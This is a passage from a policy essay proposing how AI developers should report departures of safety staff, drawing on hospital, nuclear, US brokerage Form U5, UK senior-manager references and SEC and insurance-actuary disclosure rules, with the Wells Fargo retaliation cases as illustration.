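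Exit filings will probably work better for resignations than for reassignments or lost authority. A resignation is hard to hide and leaves the company little room for interpretation. With the other two, the company decides what to call the change, and outsiders may never find out about it.

Penalties for not reporting seem to increase reporting. Levine and Wolfe describe a University of Washington study which found that hospitals in states with strong penalties were 40% more likely to have reported an action over five years than hospitals in states with none. The researchers adjusted for differences between the hospitals, but states that choose strong penalties may also differ in other ways. The federal penalty, three years without legal immunity for disciplinary reviews, was much less of a threat, and no hospital had received it by November 2008.

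### Closing the loopholes

A company could remove "safety" from someone's title and claim that the post was no longer on the register. Employers have used titles this way to avoid overtime pay, which US law doesn't require for some salaried managers. *Too Many Managers* (Cohen, Gurun and Ozel) found that managerial titles were almost five times as common just above the salary threshold for this exemption. Some front desk clerks, for example, had become "Directors of First Impression". The paper estimated that employers saved about 13.5% in pay for each such manager.

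In overtime law, the Department of Labor looks at duties and does not accept a job title as proof that someone is exempt, as National Law Review explains. An AI rule should also look at duties, and should require a company to notify the regulator before it removes a post from the register.

A company might transfer a safety lead to a product team in January, then treat their resignation in April as the loss of a product manager. The transfer should therefore trigger a filing, with a second filing if the person leaves the company within, say, 12 months of holding the covered role. A longer period would catch more delayed exits but produce more notices about people who left for unrelated reasons.

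**Consultancy arrangements.** A company could keep a departing safety lead as an occasional adviser and say the person had not left. It could also give safety work to contractors from the start, so no employee held the role. The rule should apply to whoever performs the duties, under any kind of contract, and require a filing when that person gives them up, even if some advisory work continues. Adopting the airline requirement that post-holders serve full-time would also stop a company from filling a post in name only.

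Someone may stop work in March but stay on the payroll until September, so a filing period that starts at the formal end date could start months late. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules on the medical use of radioactive material, a hospital or clinic must notify the Commission within 30 days after a Radiation Safety Officer "permanently discontinues performance of duties", even if the officer is still being paid. An AI rule could start the filing period when the person gives or receives notice, stops performing the role, or loses access to the systems the role requires, whichever comes first.

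The word "permanently" leaves a gap, because a company can call any absence temporary. An AI rule could treat more than 30 days away from a covered role as an exit, with an exception for medical and parental leave. Companies might then keep absences just under the limit or define them in something other than days. A restriction defined by number of operations led to a dispute in Texas, where a hospital required a surgeon to have a proctor for his next five bowel operations, according to the law firm Hall Render (2017). The court held that the hospital should not have reported this, because five operations would not necessarily take more than 30 days. The hospital appealed. Under current NPDB guidance, only the actual length of the restriction counts, not the number of cases.

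The rule should add up absences over 12 months so that a company can't restart the clock by bringing someone back for a day. The NRC's rules let a hospital or clinic use a temporary Radiation Safety Officer for up to 60 days a year, according to FindLaw. A similar limit would stop an AI developer from leaving an acting head in charge of safety indefinitely.

Some exits will still go unreported, so the regulator needs a way to find them. Levine and Wolfe describe a model state law under which a hospital's chief executive would file a yearly list of disciplinary actions, or state that there had been none. An AI developer could file a yearly list of everyone who had held a covered role, with start and end dates. If someone on last year's list was missing from this year's without an exit filing, the regulator would know whom to ask about.

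## The employer's stated reasons under the US brokerage Form U5

Once a departure triggers a filing, the company has to say why the person left. US brokerage firms have had to do this for decades. When someone registered to sell securities leaves, the firm files a notice called Form U5 with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that writes and enforces rules for brokers under the SEC's supervision. Many bank employees hold the same registration, so banks file the form too.

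### What the firm must file

The firm must file Form U5 within 30 days after the person's registration ends and give the person a copy at the same time, according to FINRA's *Obligation to Provide Timely, Complete and Accurate Information on Form U5*. Someone authorized to sign for the firm must verify that the contents are accurate and complete.

FINRA's *Uniform Termination Notice for Securities Industry Registration* (2009) has five boxes for the reason a person left: voluntary, discharged, permitted to resign, deceased and other. The employer must add an explanation for "discharged", "permitted to resign" or "other". *A Question of Privilege*, by the law firm Bressler, confirms that the employer need not describe the circumstances of a voluntary departure.

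The firm then answers yes or no to questions about the person who left:

- Is a government body or industry regulator investigating them, or was one doing so when they left?
- Does the firm have them under internal review for fraud, theft or breaking investment rules?
- During their time at the firm, did they face a felony charge or certain lesser charges, or did a court convict them?
- Did a regulator discipline them?
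- Did customers accuse them of improper sales practices, in a case that is still open, that the customer won, or that ended in a settlement of $15,000 or more?
- Did they leave after someone accused them of fraud, breaking investment rules or failing to supervise others?

A firm that answers "yes" to any question must fill in a further page of details. Each question must be answered separately, so a firm that has already explained a dismissal in the reason box must still answer "yes" to the last question if it applies, even when the accusation came from someone else, such as a sister company. FINRA does not accept "violated firm policy" as a full explanation, and the firm must name the policy and describe the conduct.

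Suppose a broker resigns on 1 March while the firm is checking whether she forged a client's signature. The firm has until 31 March to file Form U5 and must answer "yes" to the question about internal reviews. If the review clears her in June, the firm must amend the form to give the review's end date and findings. FINRA's *Individual Form Filing* (2015) also requires a firm that changes its stated reason for a departure to explain the basis for the change. The broker remains under regulators' jurisdiction for at least two years and may have to answer their questions about her time at the firm.

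### What the public can see

Regulators use the forms to open investigations and decide who may hold a licence, while brokerage firms use them in hiring. Investors see only some of the information on BrokerCheck, FINRA's free website for looking up a broker's history.

Rule 8312 bars FINRA from publishing the reason for termination or anything the firm reported about an internal review. Answers to the other questions can appear three business days after FINRA processes the form. The delay used to be 15 days and was meant to give the broker time to comment, according to an SEC notice on Justia (2015).

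As a result, an investor can learn that a broker left after an accusation of fraud, but not that a firm discharged a broker for "failure to perform job duties". A prospective employer can learn both, so hiding the stated reason from the public does little for someone whose main worry is finding another job in the industry.

### The broker's ways of fighting back

FINRA advises people who leave a firm to check the form and tell their former employer about any mistakes. Its June 2025 guide, *Accessing Form U5 in FinPro*, explains how to view the form online, which should help people who never received their copy.

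If the firm will not change the form, the broker can add a comment to BrokerCheck or dispute the entry with FINRA. Neither helps with the stated reason for termination, because FINRA accepts comments and disputes only about information that BrokerCheck displays. The dispute process is weak even for displayed entries. When the broker's documents do not settle the matter, FINRA usually asks the firm that made the entry whether it is accurate. If the firm says it is, the entry stays and the broker cannot appeal.

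The remaining option for a broker who disputes an entry is legal action, usually before FINRA's arbitrators. In NPR's *Workers Say Wells Fargo Unfairly Scarred Their Careers* (2016), employment lawyer Scott Matasar said that a case costs tens of thousands of dollars and that the employee carries a relatively high burden of proof. He also said some major banks will not hire anyone whose form suggests a sales violation. A broker may therefore have to pay for a case while the disputed entry keeps them out of work.

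Some brokers do win disputes over their Form U5. Aaron Olson left Wells Fargo in August 2020, and the bank later amended his form to accuse him of taking confidential client information. Arbitrators called the amendment "both vindictive and defamatory" and found that the bank had treated worse cases differently. They awarded him $1.4 million and ordered the entry expunged from his record, according to Financial Planning's *Wells Fargo must pay ex-rep $1.4M over ‘vindictive’ U5 amendment*. Wells Fargo said it believed it had followed FINRA's requirements. A lawyer who represents advisers told the publication that many firms try hard to get the form right, but that others have used it to gain an advantage over someone leaving for a competitor. He called FINRA enforcement over defamatory forms "few and far between".

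Olson's case also shows that the duty to amend, which exists to keep the record accurate, gives a firm a second chance to harm a former employee after seeing where they have gone. An AI regulator should keep the original filing and the amendment together, with the dates and the company's reason for the change.

### Protection from defamation claims

If a broker sues over a false statement on a Form U5, the law may protect the employer. A qualified privilege protects the employer unless the broker proves malice, which means that the employer acted out of spite, knew the statement was false, or recklessly ignored whether it was. An absolute privilege protects the employer even if it lied.

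In *Rosenberg v MetLife, Inc.* (2007), New York's highest court held by four votes to two, in an opinion by Judge Graffeo, that an employer's statements on Form U5 are absolutely privileged. MetLife had dismissed Chaskie Rosenberg in 2003 and written on his form that he appeared to have broken company policies on speculative insurance sales and might have been an accessory to money laundering. Rosenberg called the charges completely untrue and said he believed the company had dismissed him for being a Hasidic Jew. A jury found MetLife not liable for discrimination, but no jury considered the libel claim because the trial judge had already thrown it out on grounds of absolute privilege.

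The majority reasoned that firms must file the form and that it is often a regulator's first sign of misconduct. It considered the form the first step in a disciplinary process, in which people should be able to speak without fear of a lawsuit. It added that a broker could still ask an arbitrator or court to remove a false entry.

Judge Pigott, dissenting, pointed out that most forms lead to no regulatory action, so the broker never gets a hearing to answer them, yet prospective employers in the industry have to read them. He argued that qualified privilege already protects honest employers, citing cases that applied it under Illinois, Tennessee and Florida law, and that truth is also a complete defence. New York courts have kept to the majority's rule. In *Raparthi v Clarke*, a New York appeals court dismissed another broker's defamation claim because the statements were on a Form U5.

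Absolute privilege lets a manager report an honest suspicion without fear of a lawsuit, but it also protects a vindictive manager. Qualified privilege leaves the victim a remedy, though an expensive one, and may encourage company lawyers to cut the explanation to the minimum. Neither opinion offers evidence of how firms behave, so it is unclear whether New York's rule has made firms more candid on the forms.

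The majority's argument would be weaker for an AI company's account of a safety researcher. Safety researchers have no licensing body, so the company's filing would not start a disciplinary proceeding, and qualified privilege should be enough. Absolute privilege is easier to justify when the departing researcher reports a danger to a regulator. The New York court relied on an earlier decision that gave absolute privilege to a letter accusing a lawyer of misconduct, sent to a bar association's grievance committee. A researcher's report about a company resembles that letter more than a Form U5 does. Absolute privilege would also protect a researcher who lied, but a false report would do less damage if the regulator kept it confidential while checking it.

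### The Wells Fargo allegations

In September 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties after staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank said it had fired about 5,300 people over the accounts. Some former employees then told NPR that the bank had punished them for objecting to the practice.

Jeremy, who gave only his first name, had worked at a Wells Fargo branch in Los Angeles since 2005 and said he repeatedly told managers about the fake accounts. He said that in late 2008 the bank gave him a choice between quitting and facing an investigation into whether he had opened accounts without permission. He quit and was out of work for six months before a hiring manager at another bank told him about his Form U5. Wells Fargo had written on the form that he admitted opening unauthorised accounts, which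 Jeremy said was untrue.

David, from a Florida branch, said he had called Wells Fargo's ethics hotline. The bank wrote that it dismissed him for accepting a credit card application signed by the applicant's relative. David did not deny the basic facts, but said his manager had approved it and that the real reason was retaliation. His case is harder to judge than Jeremy's because an employer can retaliate by enforcing a rule it usually ignores, so a form that accurately describes what the employee did can still mislead readers about why the employer acted.

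Three senators, Elizabeth Warren, Robert Menendez and Ron Wyden, took up the allegations in a letter to the bank's chief executive (U.S. Senate (2016)). They had obtained figures from FINRA:

| Wells Fargo and Form U5 | Number |
|---|---|
| Forms filed from 2011 to 2015 | 17,751 |
| Forms giving the reason as "discharged", "permitted to resign" or "other" | 3,354 |
| People fired over the fake accounts, 2011 to 2016 | about 5,300 |
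| Of these, people who had been registered with FINRA | slightly more than 600 |
| Of these, people whose registration ended over issues covered by the 2016 settlement | 207 |

The senators could not tell what the bank had reported about the remaining 400 or so registered employees, or whether it had filed forms for them. FINRA called its figures preliminary.

The senators took the 207 filings as proof that Wells Fargo had known a great deal about the fraud long before the settlement. But each form was about one employee's misconduct, and the 207 made up only about 1% of the bank's filings. Someone reading them one at a time would have seen a series of dishonest bankers and missed that the bank's sales targets were producing them. Warren told NPR that the system "wasn't designed to catch" bank-wide fraud (*Senators Investigate Reports Wells Fargo Punished Workers* (2016)). A regulator receiving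 AI exit filings should therefore compare those from the same company as they arrive.

In December 2016 FINRA opened a phone line for 90 days and invited former Wells Fargo employees to report problems with their forms. Some had complained that they did not receive a copy within the 30 days, and others that the reason given for their departure was wrong. FINRA does not appear to have published what it found.

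The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which investigates many federal whistleblower complaints, did reach findings on several dismissals. It ordered the bank to reinstate a branch manager in Pomona, California, and pay $577,500, after finding that her reports of unauthorised accounts had contributed to her firing in 2011 (OSHA (2017)). It had ordered about $5.4 million for another manager a few months earlier, according to MPR News' *Wells Fargo will fight OSHA order to pay whistleblower $5.4 million* (2017). In 2022 it ordered more than $22 million for a senior manager in commercial banking who had alleged financial misconduct (*US Department of Labor orders Wells Fargo to pay more than $22M* (2022)). These findings make the former employees' accounts more believable, but they concern firings and do not establish that the bank used Form U5 to retaliate.

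Wells Fargo contested the findings in the Pomona case. It told reporters it fired the manager because colleagues repeatedly complained about how she treated them, and that investigators had not interviewed several witnesses who could confirm this (ThinkAdvisor (2018)). A spokeswoman told Morning Consult that the bank worked to make its U5 forms "accurate and fair", and that former employees could add comments or ask for a review (*Finra Seeks Information From Fired Wells Fargo Employees* (2016)). The bank also called the retaliation claims disturbing, said it was investigating them, and set up a team to help former employees who wanted to return. It later introduced outside legal review for some retaliation claims, according to Financial Planning's *Wells Fargo bends to critics in its latest response to scandals*.

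### Evidence on misconduct records

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) bears on the separate question of whether a public record of misconduct keeps bad brokers out of the industry. The study uses BrokerCheck to follow about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counts six of FINRA's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including criminal offences and disputes that customers won. About 7% of advisers had such a record, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

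Employers reacted strongly to misconduct. NBER's later summary, *The Labor Market for Financial Misconduct*, puts yearly job turnover at 48% among advisers with recent misconduct, 29 percentage points higher than among other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs after misconduct found another in the industry within a year. Out of 100 advisers with recent misconduct, then, about 52 keep their jobs and 21 move to another firm within a year, so roughly three-quarters stay in the industry. Those who move tend to join firms that pay less and have more staff with misconduct records.

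Disclosure therefore hurts these advisers' careers without removing most of them. The study cannot show how accurate employers' stated reasons are, because BrokerCheck omits them. It also provides little evidence about people like Jeremy, who complains that the employer invented the misconduct.

Expungement is meant to protect people in that position, but it can also erase accurate information. In *Deleting misconduct*, Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) collected 6,660 requests that brokers filed from 2007 to 2016 to remove allegations made by customers or firms. The requests covered about 12% of all such allegations. Arbitrators granted 84% of the requests they decided on the merits.

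Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. Brokers who ask for expungement may already be riskier than average, so this figure alone does not show that expungement causes misconduct. To separate the two explanations, Honigsberg and Jacob used the randomness in how FINRA picks arbitrators. A computer draws up a random list of candidates for each case, and the two sides then strike out names and rank the rest. Some brokers draw a lenient list and others a strict one by chance, so comparing them comes close to a randomized experiment.

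The comparison applies to borderline cases, in which the arbitrator's leniency decides the result. Brokers who won those cases later had 0.31 more years with a new allegation than brokers who lost, counting allegations they eventually had expunged. The winners were also 21 percentage points less likely to leave their firm. Much of the increase came from allegations that brokers later had expunged. If arbitrators were right to remove those allegations, some of the apparent misconduct never happened, but if they were wrong, expungement was helping repeat offenders clear their records.

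Honigsberg and Jacob conclude that regulators should do more to check allegations before publishing them and rely less on deleting them afterwards. This seems right for AI exit filings too. If an entry turns out to be false, the regulator could remove it from the public record but keep a sealed copy with the correction, so it could still notice a company that often files false accounts.

### Turning the form around

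Form U5 would have revealed almost nothing about most of the AI departures that attracted attention. If OpenAI had filed one when David Robinson resigned, it would have ticked "voluntary" and given the date. Unless someone had accused him of something, it would have answered "no" to every question. The form has no place for his criticisms of the company. For the safety executive it fired in January 2026, OpenAI would have had to report its contested accusation of discrimination, but not any disagreement over safety.

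The form works this way because it is meant to catch dishonest brokers and protect customers from them when they move between firms. The old employer usually knows the most about such a broker. In frontier AI, the danger usually remains at the company after the employee leaves. Copying the form unchanged would let the company accuse its critic without requiring it to disclose anything about its own conduct.

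The structure of the questions is still useful if they are about the company:

| Form U5 question about the broker | Equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Is a regulator investigating the person? | Is a regulator investigating safety work that the person ran or reviewed? |
| Is the firm reviewing the person's conduct? | Is the company still reviewing a safety concern that the person raised? |
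| Have customers complained about the person? | Has anyone reported serious harm from a model that the person assessed? |
| Did the person leave after an accusation against them? | Did the person leave after objecting to a release or reporting a safety failure? |

The company should answer these questions for every covered departure, including voluntary ones. It should also have to report the outcome of any open review, as brokerage firms must, so that it can't answer "under review" and never mention the concern again. The signed verification and the leaver's copy of the form are also worth keeping. The 30-day deadline is too long for a warning about a model due for release next week, so the company could report the departure within a few days and give its full account later.

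Who receives the form also matters. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark proposes a self-regulatory body for AI companies, partly modelled on FINRA, with a board made up of a representative from each member company and independent directors. The body could pay market wages, so it might attract staff who understand the technology. But if the board had access to exit filings, the body would be a poor recipient for them, because a company's representative could help oversee the handling of complaints against that company.

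Some information about the person may still be necessary. A future employer would have good reason to want to know if a researcher had stolen model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The company could report such findings in a separate, non-public section after giving the person a chance to respond. UK financial firms already send misconduct information directly to the next employer in a prescribed reference form.

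## Notices and references under the UK financial rules

US brokerage firms use a single form to notify the regulator and warn the next employer. UK financial firms do these separately. When a senior manager leaves, the firm sends a notice to its regulator, and it writes a reference only when a new employer asks for one. Rules for AI developers could therefore require the notice without the reference.

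### Who the regime covers

Both duties belong to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which is run by two regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and insurers. The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the regime to a parliamentary commission, which complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility for failures around the 2008 financial crisis "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The regime began with banks in 2016 and reached insurers in 2018 and most other financial firms in 2019.

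The most senior people, such as chief executives, finance chiefs and the chairs of important board committees, need a regulator's approval before they start. The firm writes a statement of responsibilities for each of them, setting out what that person must answer for. The regulators also require firms to give certain responsibilities, including the firm's approach to whistleblowing, to a named senior manager.

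Below them are certified staff, whose work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The firm, not the regulators, must decide every year whether each one is "fit and proper", meaning honest and competent enough for the job. Nearly everyone else who works in finance has to follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators.

An AI rule could use statements of responsibility even if no regulator approved appointments. Such statements would have shown who was responsible for preparedness at OpenAI after the company spread that work across several teams. FCA guidance now discourages firms from splitting a prescribed responsibility between more than two senior managers.

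### From resignation to the next job

Suppose a bank's head of risk resigns and stops work on Monday 7 September 2026, while the bank is investigating whether she hid losses from the board. The bank has ten business days, until 21 September, to send the regulator a notice called Form C. The Bank of England's *Form C* (2020) requires the bank to state the functions the person is giving up and the date, and marks which reasons for leaving call for earlier notice.

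Resigning under investigation is one of those reasons. The bank must warn the regulator as soon as practicable, and where possible within one business day of learning that such a notice will be necessary. A phone call to the bank's usual supervisor is enough, but the FCA says a voicemail probably is not. A firm must give the same early warning when it dismisses or suspends a senior manager, or learns something else that casts doubt on the person's fitness.

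Form C also covers retirements, deaths and moves to another job inside the firm, so a quiet reassignment like Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's at OpenAI would have required the form. Sick leave and parental leave do not require it as long as the firm keeps the job open, but the firm must tell the regulator about an absence of more than 12 weeks.

If a senior manager's post suddenly falls vacant, an unapproved stand-in can cover it, but the bank must apply for approval of a replacement within 12 weeks. Many firms must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires, including details of unresolved or possible rule breaches. An AI company could have the same duty, so that a new head of safety would learn which test results had worried the last one.

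If the bank disciplines the head of risk for breaking the conduct rules, it must report that too. The report is due within seven business days for a senior manager, while most other cases go into an annual return. Discipline here means a formal written warning, suspension, dismissal, or a cut in pay, including pay the bank later takes back. A firm that takes none of these steps has nothing to report under this duty, though it may still have to tell the regulator about a serious breach under its general duty to be open.

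When certified staff leave, their firm must update the FCA's public directory within seven business days but does not send Form C.

### What the reference contains

Now suppose another bank wants to hire the former head of risk and asks for a reference on 1 October. Under the FCA's *SYSC 22 Regulatory references*, it must take reasonable steps to get one from her current employer and from everyone who has employed her in the past six years. Her old bank should normally answer within four weeks, by 29 October. It has to use a template with seven questions:

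- **A and B:** Did she hold an approved, certified or other listed senior post?
- **C:** Which posts did she hold, when, and did the regulator attach conditions to any approval?
- **D:** What other roles did she have?
- **E:** Did the firm conclude that she was not fit and proper, and on what facts?
- **F:** Did the firm discipline her for breaking conduct rules or for being unfit, and what was the outcome?
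- **G:** Does the firm know anything else that it reasonably considers relevant to her fitness?

The answers cover the period from six years before the request to the date of the reference. Serious misconduct has no time limit, but its age is still relevant. For example, a single minor act of dishonesty many years ago may no longer be serious enough to mention.

The unfinished investigation makes the reference difficult to write. Under FCA guidance, firms should not base references on "unproven allegations or mere suspicions", but they also should not omit suspected misconduct merely because the employee left before the investigation ended. If the bank already has enough evidence to be satisfied that she hid losses, it can say so before it knows how large they were. However, the reference rules do not require the bank to finish investigating, so if it would rather not find out, it can stop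 and leave its answer to question G as "no".

If the bank finishes its investigation in December and finds that she hid the losses, it must try to find out who employs her and send that employer a correction. The new employer must say whether she still works there. This duty to update lasts six years after she left, until September 2032.

A bank cannot promise a departing employee a clean reference in return for leaving quietly. The rules forbid any agreement that limits what a firm may disclose in a reference, including a settlement reached through Acas, the UK's employment conciliation service. The duty to inform the regulator also overrides exit agreements.

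She has less protection herself. The bank must have reasonable grounds for anything negative it writes, and to be fair it will normally need to have let her comment on the allegation. But it does not have to let her comment on the reference itself, or include her side of the story in it.

### What the reform has changed by late 2026

In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators opened consultations on making the regime cheaper. The stated aim in HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) was to reduce burdens without undermining high standards. The regulators published their first final rules on 22 April 2026, according to the government's consultation response, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Most took effect two days later, with others following in July and September, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and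 PRA finalise rules on SMCR phase 1 reforms* (2026).

The FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) shortened the expected time for a reference from six weeks to four and added the guidance on unfinished investigations. It also gave firms 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement senior manager. Previously, they had to obtain approval within that time. Firms can now send the regulator revised statements of responsibilities once every six months, though they must keep their own copies current.

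The FCA was trying hard to cut paperwork, but it barely changed the deadlines for reporting departures. It gave firms 20 business days for most updates to the public directory but kept the seven-day limit for leavers. Most respondents agreed with keeping that limit because late news of a departure creates a higher risk of fraud. Form C is still due within ten business days.

The second phase would go much further. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA expects to help save firms £229.9 million a year (EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026)). The Treasury plans to remove certification and its yearly renewal from primary legislation, according to *PS26/6* (2026), a note by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026)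 page showed the bill still in the House of Commons on 27 November, so certification remains in force.

A firm must now seek a reference before it certifies someone. Ending certification would remove that trigger for these staff unless new rules supplied another. The regulators also want to require only notification for some senior appointments that now need approval. Lawyers warned in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* that this could let unsuitable people in, which would make reliable references more important.

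### Evidence on how the regime works

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA reviewed its own data, surveyed its supervisors, interviewed practitioners and sent questionnaires to 140 firms, of which about 120 replied. Among those who replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. About 85% of firms said the references they received were always or mostly good enough to help them judge a candidate. Roughly a quarter of banks answered "always", compared with 15% of insurers.

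Companies gave these flattering answers to their own regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of about 1,500 regulated firms. A sample of 120 can be large enough if the firms are typical. The bigger weakness is that the PRA asked the firms that read the references about them, not the people the references described.

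In about four and a half years, the PRA received 104 reports of disciplinary action for misconduct against certified staff and 16 against senior managers, who held about 7,850 roles. For senior managers, that is roughly one report a year for every 2,200 roles. The PRA called the numbers modest but could not say what number would be right. The low numbers may mean that senior managers behave well, or that firms avoid formal discipline because it leads to a report.

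Firms also told the PRA that they were nervous about hiring anyone whose reference contained an adverse comment. The PRA wondered whether some firms were using references in an "unnecessarily punitive" way. In the later reviews, the complaint was nearly the opposite, that the template might not draw out adverse information at all. Both complaints can be true. If one adverse comment can end an application, a cautious firm will include one only when it has to, so the reader can learn little from a clean reference.

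Firms also complained that slow references held up recruitment, and some wanted the new four-week period to be a binding rule. The FCA kept it as guidance to leave room for complex cases. Some respondents worried about fairness and about disclosing unproven allegations.

### Should an AI company tell the next employer?

Safety leaders move between competitors, as Dylan Scandinaro did when he left Anthropic to run preparedness at OpenAI. Suppose a manager at one developer removes a failed test from a safety report, resigns, and applies to run the same kind of test at a rival. Without a reference, the rival may never find out. The duty to update references would be especially useful because a falsified result might be discovered only after the model had been in use for months. The ban on side agreements would stop the first company from promising a clean reference in exchange for a quiet resignation.

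But a reference depends on the old employer's willingness to call the conduct wrong. A bank that lost money because its head of risk hid losses has good reason to say so, but an AI company that launched on time because a manager hid a bad result would incriminate itself by doing the same. References would therefore work better against people who deceived their employer than against those who hid risks with its approval.

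These disclosures could also be used against people who objected. A researcher who refuses to sign a safety report, or sends test results to a board member without permission, may have broken a company policy. The company could record the breach accurately and leave out the reason for it. The UK fairness rules would not necessarily prevent this, since the facts would be true and documented.

A bad reference would do more harm in AI than in finance, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while someone with a bad reference from one UK bank can still apply to hundreds of other firms. A researcher who knows that a former employer can revise a reference for six years may also decide to keep quiet after leaving.

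A narrower reference would reduce these risks. It could cover only findings that someone falsified or concealed safety results, misled a regulator, or stole model weights. AI has no equivalent of the financial conduct rules, so the drafter would have to define these offences. The reference should omit Question G, because "anything else relevant" invites remarks that someone was a difficult colleague. The departing employee should receive a copy and be able to attach a reply, and the company should not be allowed to treat raising a safety concern as misconduct.

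### A notice that goes only to the regulator

Form C avoids much of the blacklisting problem because the old employer sends it to the regulator, not to competitors. But the notice is effective in finance because the regulator usually has a say in the person's next senior job. In the year to September 2020, the PRA received 1,360 applications for senior posts and approved 1,146, while firms withdrew 98. It had never formally rejected anyone. Some firms may have withdrawn because they expected a refusal, and others because their plans changed. An AI regulator with no power over appointments could learn that a manager had hidden test results but could not stop a rival from hiring that manager.

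Instead, the former employer could report a serious finding to the regulator, which would hear the person's side, check the evidence, and inform the next developer only if the finding held up. Developers would have to tell the regulator whom they were appointing to covered roles. This would be slower than a direct reference and would need investigators, but a company with a grudge would no longer decide what its competitors heard about the person.

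The best arrangement would send every exit notice to the regulator alone and reserve references to new employers for the few serious findings. Even then, the duty to give references would stop at the limits of the regulator's jurisdiction. The FCA can require references from an overseas firm only about staff of its UK branch, and it accepts that foreign law may stop other employers from answering. A manager who hid risks at a developer in one country could therefore still be hired in another without the new employer finding out.

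## Taking the departing person's statement and resolving conflicting accounts

A UK reference can leave out the employee's side. If an AI company alone wrote the exit notice, the regulator would likewise have only the company's account. The drafter therefore has to decide how to collect the departing person's statement and what the company must do when the two accounts conflict.

### Existing duties to report a disagreement

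Form 8-K, which US public companies use to report an auditor's departure, also covers departures of directors and top executives. Item 5.02(a) applies when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about the disagreement. It also applies when a director is removed for cause. The company has four business days to report the date, the director's committee posts and a brief description of the disagreement. If the director has written to the company about the circumstances, the company must file that letter too. It must also show the director its disclosure by the day it files and offer a chance to reply. The company must make any reply public within two business days of receiving it.

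Item 5.02(b) covers chief executives, finance chiefs and a few other top officers who leave, as well as directors who leave for other reasons. The company reports only the departure and its date, not the reason, and the person has no right of reply.

A company that wants to avoid embarrassment has a motive to treat a resignation over a disagreement as an ordinary exit. Hewlett-Packard did something close to this in May 2006, when Tom Perkins resigned from its board in a dispute over the company's investigation of boardroom leaks. HP reported his resignation without giving a reason because it had decided that his quarrel was with the chairman and not with the company. The SEC found in a 2007 order that Perkins had objected to how HP handled the investigation, and that this was a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices. HP settled without admitting or denying the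 findings and paid the SEC no fine. Perkins, a wealthy investor, pressed HP for months to correct the record, which few safety researchers could afford to do.

Insurance has a better model for AI. An insurer's appointed actuary signs a yearly opinion on whether the insurer has set aside enough money to pay claims. Unlike an auditor, the actuary can be an employee. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, sets out what happens when a property and casualty insurer's board replaces its actuary. The insurer must notify its home state's regulator within five business days. Within ten more, it must send a letter stating whether the two sides disagreed about the content of the opinion in the previous 24 months, including disagreements they later settled. It must also ask the former actuary in writing whether he or she agrees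 with the letter. The actuary has ten business days to answer, and the insurer forwards the answer to the regulator.

For example, if a board replaces its actuary on Monday 1 March 2027, the notice is due by 8 March and the insurer's letter by 22 March. The actuary's answer should arrive in early April.

| | Director leaves over a disagreement | Other senior exit | Insurer replaces its actuary |
|---|---|---|---|
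| Rule | Item 5.02(a) | Item 5.02(b) | NAIC instructions |
| Company's deadline | Four business days | Four business days | Five business days for the notice, ten more for the letter |
| Company's account | Date, committee posts, the disagreement | The exit and its date | Disagreements in the past 24 months, settled or not |
| Leaver's reply | Optional | None | The insurer must ask for it |

The NAIC's two stages would suit an AI company, and its definition of a disagreement translates fairly well. The AI equivalent would be a dispute over the content of a safety report, the scope of a test or a decision to release a model. However, the actuary, like an auditor, responds only to what the company has written, and does so through the company, so an AI rule would still need a separate statement that the departing employee sends directly to the regulator.

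### Voluntary or compulsory statements

Suppose 40 people leave covered roles in a year and four of them know of an unresolved hazard. If statements are voluntary and only those four file, the company can identify its critics by seeing who filed. Some of the four will stay quiet to avoid being identified. The company can also ask people not to file as part of a friendly exit, since not filing breaks no rule.

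If all 40 have to return the same form, returning it doesn't single anyone out, and failing to return it becomes unusual enough for the regulator to ask why. A company that wanted a worried researcher to answer "nothing to report" would be asking them to make a false statement to a regulator, which is much riskier than asking them not to volunteer concerns.

This protects the act of filing, but what a person writes can still identify them. When the company has to respond to a concern about a particular test, it could guess who raised it, because few people saw the results. The form should let people mark which concerns the regulator may pass on to the company. The company would respond to those, and the regulator could look into the rest without revealing that a departing employee had raised them.

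The case against compulsion is that people who don't want to speak will give evasive answers. For example, if ten leavers know of a hazard, four might report it under a voluntary rule. Under a compulsory rule, perhaps six would describe the hazard, one would decline to answer, and three would tick "nothing to report" because it is quick and safe. The regulator would gain two reports but also receive three false assurances. Those three people would also be worse off than if they had said nothing, because coming forward later would mean admitting to a false statement.

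The rule could require people to return the form but still let them answer "I prefer not to say". That option would also help someone who had hidden a bad result and would otherwise have to lie or incriminate themselves. People should have at least a year to correct an answer without penalty. If a form does not come back, it is more sensible for the regulator to phone than to fine someone who has just lost a job.

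The "nothing to report" statement should be narrow, such as "I do not know of a serious risk that the company has failed to deal with." An honest person can usually say that, but few thoughtful safety researchers could say they had no concerns at all. Requiring them to say so would train them to sign things they did not believe. The regulator should write the statement, and the company should not be allowed to make severance pay depend on the answer.

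### Written forms and interviews

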